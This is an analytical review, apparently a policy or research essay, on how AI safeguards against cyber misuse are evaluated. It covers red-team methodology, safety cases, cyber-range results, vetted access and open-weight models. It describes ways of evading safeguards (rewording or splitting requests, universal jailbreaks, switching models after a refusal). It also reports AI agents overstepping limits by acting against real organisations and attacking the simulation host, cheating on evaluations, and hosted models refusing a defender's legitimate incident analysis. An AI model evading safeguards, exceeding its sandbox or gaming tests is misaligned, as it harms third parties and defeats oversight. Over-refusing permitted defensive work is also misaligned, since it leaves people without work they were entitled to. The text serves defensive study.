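If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, these block rates would mean that a user needs about 12 attempts on average to get an answer from Astra, nearly five times the 2.4 needed for Sol. The extra attempts would hinder an attacker considerably if each one were slow or risked the attacker's account, but hardly at all if another model would do the same job.

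*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that red-team exercises usually end as soon as a model produces something harmful, so they don't establish whether anyone could have used the output. Reports on these exercises also rarely show what a motivated person could have done with ordinary tools. Vaccaro and colleagues propose giving the same task to people with ordinary tools, to an AI system alone, and to people working with the AI system. They then divide the performance of people with AI by that of people without it, so a ratio of 1 means the AI gave no help. If people can do the task only with AI, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model could turn a harmless person into a dangerous one.

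Such experiments are hard to run because researchers can't ask volunteers to carry out real attacks. They need harmless substitutes and some evidence that results on the substitutes predict results on real attacks. Vaccaro and colleagues also want samples large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

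Comparing people with and without AI partly accounts for substitution, because it counts only what people couldn't have done without AI. The comparison group has web search and documents but no AI, which is suitable for measuring how much harm AI adds in general. But a test of a safeguard on one company's model should give the comparison group access to every other model an attacker could use.

### The UK institute's five steps

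The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set out a process for AI developers in February 2025. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they are meant to stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards. Some keep attackers off the system, some stop people who have access from getting harmful help, and some keep the other safeguards working over time.
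3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are good enough, for instance from red-team exercises, fixed tests and automated attacks. Outside organisations should collect some of it or check it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, since people will keep finding new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim made at the start, and let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

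In AISI's example, the opening requirement is that safeguards must prevent users from using the model to perform malicious cyberattacks. A developer can meet that requirement in full while attackers carry out the same attacks with a rival's model. It is fair for one company to promise no more than this, but a successful evaluation then doesn't establish that attacks have become harder. The principles also leave out measures against theft of the model, and a thief would not face the developer's account checks.

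The process requires a developer to write down its claims and evidence. It doesn't specify how many hours of red-teaming are enough, because that depends on how long attackers are willing to keep trying.

### Turning red-team hours into a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through that calculation for an imaginary developer that hosts an AI assistant. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer uses refusal training, filters, identity checks and account bans, and updates its defences against new jailbreaks every 24 hours.

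Experts first write a set of harmful requests typical of those such a person would need to make. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers. They can reword a request, split it up, use other AI models or buy jailbreaks, and the developer pays them for success. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unprotected model's. Each red-teamer's results form a curve of time spent evading safeguards against the number of requests fulfilled.

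Constant bans would interrupt the exercise, so the developer leaves the red-teamers' accounts open, tells them when it would have closed one, and adds time to their score. A separate team finds out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks. The developer then combines all the curves and extends them to estimate the effort for larger numbers of requests.

The next ingredient is a time-cost curve, which gives a novice's chance of success after a certain amount of time. Experts estimate one curve for a world without the assistant and another for the assistant with no safeguards. The red-team results then shift the unprotected curve:

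p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the attacker has made, Q is the number the attacker can make per week on an unprotected assistant, and E(r) is the time the attacker spends evading safeguards to get r answers. If an attacker needs 20 answers and can use five a week, the work takes four weeks without safeguards. If getting those 20 answers past the safeguards takes another eight weeks, the attacker needs 12 weeks to have the same chance of success.

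Whether 12 weeks is long enough depends on what Clymer and colleagues call willingness to pay, the spread of how much time different people would put into an attempt. Combining it with the time-cost curve gives the expected harm per year:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts, D is the average damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how likely an attacker is to spend that much time. The assistant's contribution is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant. (The paper's formula for the case with no assistant uses the unprotected assistant's curve, which must be a slip, since the text defines a separate curve for that case.)

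The developer releases the assistant only if its estimated contribution to risk is below a chosen threshold. Red-teamers keep working after the release, and if the estimate is heading above the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. One simulation included the release of a universal jailbreak, a method that works on any request. Risk took three months to cross the threshold after that, so a month would have been fast enough.

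This is a large improvement on a refusal rate, because the developer must state how much delay is enough and why. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with very uncertain inputs and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can choose each assumption so that it overstates the risk. That is much harder to do for a route nobody has thought of.

### The claim that only one pathway matters

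The safety case measures a single pathway, meaning a route or a group of similar routes. Claim C1 justifies this. In the full argument, the claim is that the assistant can raise risk above the threshold only through the named pathway. The only evidence Clymer and colleagues list for it is experts' assessment of tests of the model's dangerous abilities. Every later measurement, however careful, depends on those experts having been right.

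The paper's summary gives a shorter, stricter version of C1, which rules out any risk except from helping novices along that pathway. That would be hard to defend for hacking because, judging from the recovered logs, skilled attackers seem to get more out of agents than beginners do. The longer version has a different problem, which is that several other pathways could each add less than the threshold and still push the total above it.

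C1 is more plausible for some harms than others. If every route to a harm requires the same rare skill or material, experts may be able to list the routes with some confidence. The paper's examples tend to be harms of this kind, and parts of its argument mention pathogens. An intruder who wants a company's data has far more routes to choose from, and a general-purpose agent can help with most of them.

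The calculation also leaves out substitution within the named pathway. It assumes that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant, and only spend longer on each. A real attacker might drop a request that the model always refuses and solve the problem another way. The red-team rules partly make up for this by letting red-teamers start with the easiest requests.

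Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to write a representative set of requests when a harm has many routes. They suggest testing tasks that are unusually easy to get past the safeguards, such as malware tasks that closely resemble legitimate programming. If red-teamers can't get help with those, attackers probably can't get help with harder ones. This is a sensible way to cover many requests to one model. But models have to help with ordinary programming, so a safeguard may never pass such a test, and a pass would not apply to routes that use a different model or none.

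An appendix suggests covering each stage of the harm in the proportions a malicious user would need. This makes the developer less likely to overlook a step on a known route, but an unknown route may have different stages.

### An example with 100 would-be attackers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people want to carry out a certain attack. Anyone who puts in the time needed succeeds, and everyone takes the quickest route. Without safeguards, the attack takes four weeks, and 30 of the 100 would spend that long. Safeguards raise the time to 12 weeks, and only five people would spend that long. The developer concludes that the safeguards stop 25 people.

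But there is another route that the developer didn't measure. It takes five weeks, and 25 people would spend that.

| Situation | Quickest route | People who succeed | People the safeguards stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 4 weeks | 30 | None |
| Safeguards, no other route | 12 weeks | 5 | 25 |
| Safeguards, other route open | 5 weeks | 25 | 5 |

The safeguards stop five people, not 25, even if the red team measured the 12 weeks perfectly. If better safeguards on the same route raised the time from 12 weeks to 24, the red-team result would look twice as good, but 25 people would still succeed.

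This assumes that everyone knows about the other route. If only half did, the five people willing to spend 12 weeks and about ten of the other 20 would still succeed, so the safeguards would stop 15. An agent that can suggest and carry out alternatives would bring the number stopped back towards five.

It also matters whether the other route uses the same assistant. Suppose attackers on that route send the assistant requests that the experts left out of their set, and nobody could succeed without the assistant. Then C1 is false, and the assistant adds 25 successful attackers instead of the five that the developer estimated.

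If the other route instead uses a rival's model, 25 people would succeed even if this assistant didn't exist. Without safeguards, the assistant would add five more, and the safeguards stop those five. C1 can then be true and the safety case sound, because the protected assistant adds no risk, even though 25 people still carry out the attack. A developer deciding whether to release a product may reasonably care most about how much risk it adds, but a government or a possible victim needs to know how many attacks succeed.

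The other route may also open after release. In mid-2026, AISI found that two leading downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A red team that tests only the developer's own safeguards would miss this change. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which summarises the safety case, accepts that developers will probably have to revise their argument when new pathways appear or when parts of an attack that don't involve AI get easier.

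### Looking for the expensive stages

Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis starts from the attacks instead of from one model's safeguards. From the 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and from other incident data, Rodriguez and colleagues selected seven attack patterns:

- phishing
- malware
- floods of traffic that knock a service offline
- interception of other people's communications
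- SQL injection
- attacks through flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about
- malicious code planted in web pages that other people visit

They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that take the most effort, and chose 50 hacking challenges to test whether AI could reduce that effort.

Rodriguez and colleagues checked their choice of bottlenecks against 13 major attacks since 2010, including the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. They asked ten of Google's security experts to estimate the working days and money that a typical Google specialist without AI would need to repeat each stage. They counted a stage as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

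| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |

Rodriguez and colleagues use this kind of analysis to argue for targeted defence. Defenders can't strengthen everything, but they can use the cost of each attack stage to decide what to strengthen first, which they can't do with a model's score in a hacking contest. On these averages, a control that doubled the cost of weaponization would make the whole attack about 36% more expensive, while one that doubled the cost of installation would add only 3%.

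The same table illustrates their warning about cost collapse. Suppose AI made weaponization 90% cheaper and changed nothing else. The whole attack would cost about a third less, and weaponization would fall to 5% of the new total. Doubling its cost would then add 5% to the total instead of 36%. Exploitation and delivery would rise to 14% and 12% and become the new bottlenecks. A defender who had spent most of the budget on countering weaponization would have chosen correctly on the old figures, but that spending would now add little to the attacker's total cost.

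Each stage's share of the total cost can also stay the same even when the total falls. If AI made every stage 90% cheaper, the shares would not change, although the attack would cost a tenth as much. The analysis therefore has to track total cost as well as where the bottlenecks are.

The experts estimated the cost of repeating past attacks and the least that each stage might require from a sophisticated attacker. They did not estimate the cost of different routes to the same result. For data breaches, costs were spread more evenly across the stages than for other attacks, so a defender has less to gain from concentrating on one stage. An attacker who finds phishing too expensive can also switch to one of the other six patterns, which may have bottlenecks at different stages.

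The cost analysis is less outdated than the model's score. The old Gemini model that took the 50 challenges could run only 30 commands on each, and it often mistyped them or kept trying small variations of one idea.

### When the agent gets only the goal

A cyber range is a simulated network on which evaluators can watch an agent carry out a whole attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports AISI's results for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. One range simulated a 32-step attack on a company network. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run completed 22 steps. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no technical skill.

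AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the company attack in six of ten attempts. The model also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. Both networks were small and undefended, and the agents started with access to them. The results therefore show that an agent could complete a long attack, but not that it could get past working controls.

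AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It had separate networks for office work, administration and research, a dedicated machine for administrators, software that monitored each computer for attacks, and protected internal traffic. The earlier company range had weak defences, but nobody had deliberately left a way through this one, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both OpenAI models named in the title took control of the research network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

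The agents received only the goal. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The five hours in the headline presumably refers to one of the faster runs.

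Zero Energy is the best evidence here that an agent can find a route nobody has prepared for it, but it is weaker evidence about how well real defences would work. AISI tested the models without their safeguards against hacking. No security team was watching, so an agent could make noisy mistakes without anyone responding. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. AISI had to turn off a group of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

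A misconfigured router in the range also let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, Zorz reports. AISI had built the range with SpecterOps, a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its design. If specialists can overlook a route in a small network they designed themselves, a claim like C1 about the outside world needs more support than expert judgement.

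Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports similar results from tests on real software and hardware, without planted flaws or set paths. On the hard challenges, the success rate rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, although neither model solved any challenges in the top category. On a separate set of attack scenarios, the average rose from 27% to 59%.

OpenAI's own rules include this kind of test. A model reaches the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold.

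These results don't fit easily into the safety case from Clymer and colleagues, which assumes that attempts last more than two weeks and allows a month to respond. If someone found a universal jailbreak for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, an attacker could finish about 45 consecutive runs of 15.4 hours in that month. The safety case also assumes that an attacker gains nothing from extra requests. This suits a person working through advice better than an agent, whose median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open question.

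### Ability with the safeguards off, refusals with them on

OpenAI measured how often GPT-6 Astra refuses requests with its safeguards on, but not whether an attacker reaches a goal. AISI measured whether the goal was reached in its range tests, but with the safeguards off. Neither result shows how often a malicious customer of the public model could take over a network like Zero Energy. To measure that, evaluators would have to run the range with the safeguards on and let the attacker reword requests, divide up the work or take it to another model.

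Switching models partway through an attack may take less time and money than starting again. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model that saved both by building on a different model's progress against the same target. A refusal halfway through an attack might therefore delay an attacker only until another model continues the work. RAND also recommends tests with active defenders, because ranges of passive, vulnerable machines may soon be too easy to reveal differences between models. Active defenders would also let evaluators measure the value of controls that detect attacks, which Zero Energy did not.

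Recording only success or failure would miss much of what these tests can measure. If a new control had raised the cost of a typical Zero Energy run from $168 to $1,680, GPT-6.2 Astra might still have succeeded 12 times out of 12 with a large enough budget, and the control would have appeared useless. Comparing the cost of the cheapest successful run with and without the control would show the difference. It would also show whether the attacker could switch to another route at almost the same cost.

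Tests of single controls are still useful for finding out what to repair, because when an agent takes over a whole network, the result doesn't show which protections failed and which the agent bypassed. Evaluators have to read the record of the run to find this out. They may also find that the agent succeeded by exploiting the test instead of the target, since AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

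Letting an agent choose its route can also be dangerous. In August 2026, AISI disclosed a comparison of two ranges, covering seven models and 122 runs, in which agents went beyond the exercise and took action against real people and organisations. An evaluator who lets an agent try anything needs strong limits on what the agent can reach. Tests of controls on AI systems that developers don't trust also let the adversary, here the AI system itself, choose its strategy.

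Evaluators can also use agents to find routes they have missed. In July 2026, AISI described using several leading models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform. One model found a five-step route that let an ordinary user access other users' work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost less than £150, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. A developer could test a claim like C1 in the same way before relying on it. One new route would disprove the claim, but an unsuccessful search would support it only to the extent that the agent was at least as good as the attackers at finding routes.

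## Controls placed where many routes meet

When several routes lead to the same goal, a defender can save work by guarding a step those routes share. If the attacker relies on a hosted model, one such step is getting an account with the company that runs it. Most intruders also have to log in to the target's systems, move between machines and avoid notice, whichever model they use.

### Vetted access at the AI company

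Identity checks and account bans restrict who can use the company's model, so they cover every route that depends on it. An attacker without an account can't submit any request, including one reworded or divided up to get past a filter. A ban lasts only until the attacker opens another account, so it works better when identity checks make new accounts hard to get. Identity checks can also help a monitor link one person's requests when the requests alone may not show the connection.

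OpenAI and Anthropic now use such checks to decide who gets a model with fewer restrictions on hacking. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue removes the separate safety filters around GPT-5.6 Sol for defensive work such as investigating a break-in. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to find unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits. The company restricts its newer models more tightly. According to OpenAI, only Red customers get fewer refusals of hacking requests from GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over AISI's hardest test network. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval and accepts requests only from internet addresses on an approved list.

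Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Most users allowed | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Tests of power grids and similar systems | Organisations | 25 | None set |

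Individuals must show government identification and may have to take a live selfie. Red teams need background checks and evidence of their past work or qualifications. Anthropic reviews Specialized applicants with the US government, and it normally keeps members' data to look for misuse.

Members must also replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 the Defense tier will no longer accept long-lived keys. This addresses a weakness of account bans. The extortion group in Anthropic's 2026 report used one victim's key for about three weeks, and under the seven-day rule it would have had to steal at least two more. But the rule covers only programme members, so a key stolen from an ordinary customer still gives access to the standard models, which were enough for many of the attackers in the incident reports.

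OpenAI has measured how much more an approved customer can do. In its test of advanced hacking requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Blue access raised Sol's figure only to 2.0%, because the model itself still refused most of these requests after OpenAI removed the filters. The test shows how much depends on vetting customers correctly, but it doesn't measure how much misuse the vetting prevents. To estimate that, OpenAI would need to know how many attackers it approved by mistake, and how many of those it rejected gave up instead of using another model.

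Vetting can go wrong. OpenAI withdrew Blue access from some individuals after finding a fault in its verification process, though its notice doesn't establish that any of them were attackers. An approved customer can also pass access on. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists several reasons for turning organisations down, including the risk that access could be diverted or that someone could compel the customer to give it. A less restricted account is also more valuable to a thief, which may be why OpenAI requires individual members to register a physical security key.

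### Attackers who run their own model

None of this affects an attacker who uses an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* to every control a developer can apply: filtering the training data, safety training, editing the model's internal workings, output filters and restricted access. The attacker can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't update them or recall the downloaded copies.

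The assumed attacker wants money from many victims and is short mainly of labour. Such an attacker can profit from an agent that usually fails, because each attempt costs little and a few successes cover the cost of the rest. If so, restricting the best models may not help.

Government tests support much of this. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, did not stop it from attempting attacks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks but complied when asked again. On tasks that V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at list prices and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker who leaves the hosted model because of its safeguards might even save money on work that both models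 can do.

The main reply is that open-weight models are still weaker. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a similar gap for GLM-5.3, a later Chinese model. But open-weight models keep getting more capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open-weight model released in October matched a closed one from June on three better-protected test networks, though neither completed AISI's hardest range.

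The gap protects hard targets more than easy ones. On the weakly defended company network in AISI's earlier tests, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. If one in ten is its true rate, an attacker would need about 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of success, which is feasible if nobody notices the failures. But when UK AISI and CAISI asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. Repeated attempts help little if the model can't do a step at all. Zhuo and colleagues are therefore probably right about the poorly secured systems they expect agents to attack in bulk, but less so about well-secured ones.

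A delay of a few months can also do lasting good if defenders use it to remove flaws. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 privilege-escalation flaws in a popular operating system kernel. Once a computer has the patch for one of these flaws, no attacker can use that flaw against it, even with a downloaded model. But unpatched flaws will still be there when open-weight models catch up. If the gap holds, those models should reach the level of GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027.

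### Building attack agents for defence

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders should build the best attack agents themselves. They propose tests that cover every stage of an attack, including those that existing tests omit. They would then train agents on simulated networks, where software can check whether an attack worked, instead of giving them a fixed procedure. The strongest agents would stay inside isolated, audited test networks. Developers would use what those agents find to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws, and would release only these defensive agents widely.

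There is good evidence that attack skills help defenders. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine, and Google has issued a fix. Agents can also find attack routes that defenders have missed, as they did when AISI used them to search its own research platform.

Keeping the agents contained is the weak part of the plan. Zhuo and colleagues reject access controls partly because restricted models can leak or other developers can reproduce them. A model trained to attack could leak too. OpenAI has already gone further than they recommend by giving GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved customers instead of confining it to test networks.

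Attack agents have also acted outside their tests. AISI's agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations over 10 runs, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*. AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), so the tests lacked the isolation that Zhuo and colleagues call for. But isolation has to withstand an agent that is looking for another way to its goal. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) found that when defences blocked their attack agents, the agents started to target the system running the simulation and the defender's machine. The researchers had to add explicit limits to the agents' instructions.

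Zhuo and colleagues consider whether criminals will avoid agents because they are unreliable. The incidents of 2026 have largely settled that question in their favour. The danger in their proposal is easier to accept if the agents find many flaws that ordinary defensive tools miss and someone then fixes those flaws.

### What the safeguards cost defenders

Safeguards at the AI company can also block the people investigating an attack. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to work out what the intruding agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that this meant sending a model large amounts of real attack code, and that the company tried commercial models first, but they blocked the requests. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face later named them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused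 a large part of that work".

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The stolen credentials in the log never left its systems. Switching models, which can let attackers avoid safeguards, helped the defender here. This complicates the case against open-weight models, because without one, the safeguards on hosted models might have slowed the investigation considerably. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but does not argue for removing safeguards from hosted models.

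Other defenders have faced refusals, as Hugging Face did. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many had high refusal rates across the leading models. The vetted programmes partly address this, since both OpenAI's Blue tier and Anthropic's Defense tier cover incident response. But even a two-day review is slow when intruders are already inside, as they were over a weekend at Hugging Face. A security team therefore needs approval before an attack starts, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still face some refusals.

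The rules burden small organisations and people who work alone the most, and they don't apply to an attacker with a downloaded model. Individuals can't apply for the highest tiers, and Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. OpenAI says an individual member of Daybreak who loses every registered login method must use a recovery key and then wait 48 hours. Ordinary Daybreak access doesn't cover a security firm's work for customers, and Anthropic requires separate approval for each service a firm offers.

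### Shared controls at the target

The target's own controls apply to hosted, stolen and downloaded models alike. Each one still misses some routes:

| Control | Routes it covers | Routes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Strong authentication | Those that need a guessed, reused or phished password | Flaws that need no login, stolen sessions, insiders |
| Network segmentation | Those that cross from one part of the network to another | Damage within the first part, connections the company allows |
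| Fast patching | Those that use a flaw with a known fix | Unknown flaws, weak passwords, bad settings |
| Detection and response | Those that leave signs on a monitored system | Unmonitored systems, attacks that finish before anyone responds |
| Recovery | Those that end in deleted or altered data, or a lasting foothold | Theft of data, which a backup can't undo |

The Hugging Face break-in involved almost all of these. The agents got in through two flaws in how the company processed uploaded datasets, then collected credentials and used them to enter several internal groups of servers. Closing the flaws blocked that way in, but the stolen credentials would still have worked, so the company also replaced them and rebuilt the affected machines. Its AI-based monitoring had detected the break-in. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes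 on any day of the week, which suggests the response had been too slow. A single incident can't show how much each control contributed, because nobody can rerun it with that control removed.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 attack the same simulated networks with and without AI agents defending them. On two of the networks, they counted how many hidden markers, called flags, the attacker captured in an hour.

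| Network | No defender | One machine defended | Every machine defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The researchers described the defended machine in the small network, a web server, as a chokepoint, and its defender secured it within five minutes. But a second web server had the same flaw, so the attacker went through that one and reached all four databases. In the larger network there were ten such servers, and defending one of them made almost no difference. This is the clearest experimental example of an agent making a point mitigation nearly worthless, and the agent needed no new method because other servers had the same flaw.

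The zeros in the last column are less impressive than they look because, in the larger network, the defenders blocked traffic so broadly that every server became unreachable. A real company's customers and staff would presumably have lost access too, and the experiment didn't score the defenders on keeping services running. The experiment also showed that central control can be cheap. One Opus 4.6 agent with access to all 30 machines cost $1.31, while a separate agent on each machine cost $63 in total and achieved the same result.

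### Live defenders on larger networks

The same researchers then used more realistic exercises built for companies and armed forces. The first simulated a technology company with about 20 machines. With no defender, the attacker took full control of 11 of the 13 machines it found in just over four hours. It used only default or reused passwords and the company's own administration tools, not software flaws, so perfect patching would not have stopped it. Strong authentication could have blocked every move it made between systems.

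An Opus 4.6 defender changed all the passwords for the company's main account system but left the default password unchanged on the monitoring system, which had recorded the commands that set the new passwords. The attacker read a new administrator password from those records and still won, but it took just over 12 hours, about eight hours longer than without a defender. It fully controlled six machines, the same number as in one of the two undefended attacks, in which some workstations crashed. The delay is therefore better evidence of the defender's effect than the number of machines.

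A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. But alias2-mini changed none of those passwords and later locked itself out of its own machine. So despite the early detection, the attacker took 11 machines in under five hours, much as it had with no defender.

The second exercise simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency with strong passwords and limits on repeated logins. The attacker took over no machines against either defender. Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked its internet address 16 minutes later. The attacker spent six more hours trying to get around the block and partly succeeded through a remote-access gateway, but it never found a valid password.

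Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compare these zeros with the 16 machines the attacker took with no defender present. That attack lasted about 48 hours, whereas the defended ones ended after about five and seven hours. In its first undefended session, of just over four hours, the attacker took only three machines. The defenders probably helped, but by less than the difference between 16 and zero suggests. They also had a 30-minute head start, administrator passwords and a full map of the network. There was only one run for each combination of exercise and defender.

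The attacker in one experiment was Opus 4.6, which is now an old model. Newer OpenAI models beat AISI's hardest range, but that range had no live defender. Neither experiment shows whether a live defender could stop the newest models.

### When a point mitigation is still worth having

A point mitigation stays useful when the attacker has no easy alternative to the step it covers. If the small network had contained only one web server, five minutes of work on that server might have protected all four databases. A defender can check for this before spending money by asking what the attacker would do next if the control worked perfectly. The answer may change when someone adds a second server or when a better model makes a difficult route easy.

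A rule that blocks one known exploit can also give a company time to test and install a patch, but only until an attacker rewrites the exploit. Agents shorten that time. The Russian group in Anthropic's 2026 report, for example, had agents rebuild its malware as soon as security products detected it.

A control that attackers can get round may still produce a warning. In the second exercise, the attacker's scans and failed logins set off 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes, which led the defender to the attacker. Lohn's delay model relies on the same benefit. Someone still has to act on the warning, though, and that may not be enough. In the first exercise, Opus 4.6 detected 6,192 attempts to guess passwords and blocked the address they came from, but the attacker still got in through the monitoring system.

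Refusals by an AI model could work in the same way. The models rarely refused the attacker who breached 14 companies, and when they did, further prompting usually overcame the refusal. If each refusal had also led someone to review the account, the AI company might have caught the attacker anyway. Hugging Face's investigators would have set off the same reviews, so the reviewer would need to know who the customer was, which is easier if the company has already verified the customer's identity.
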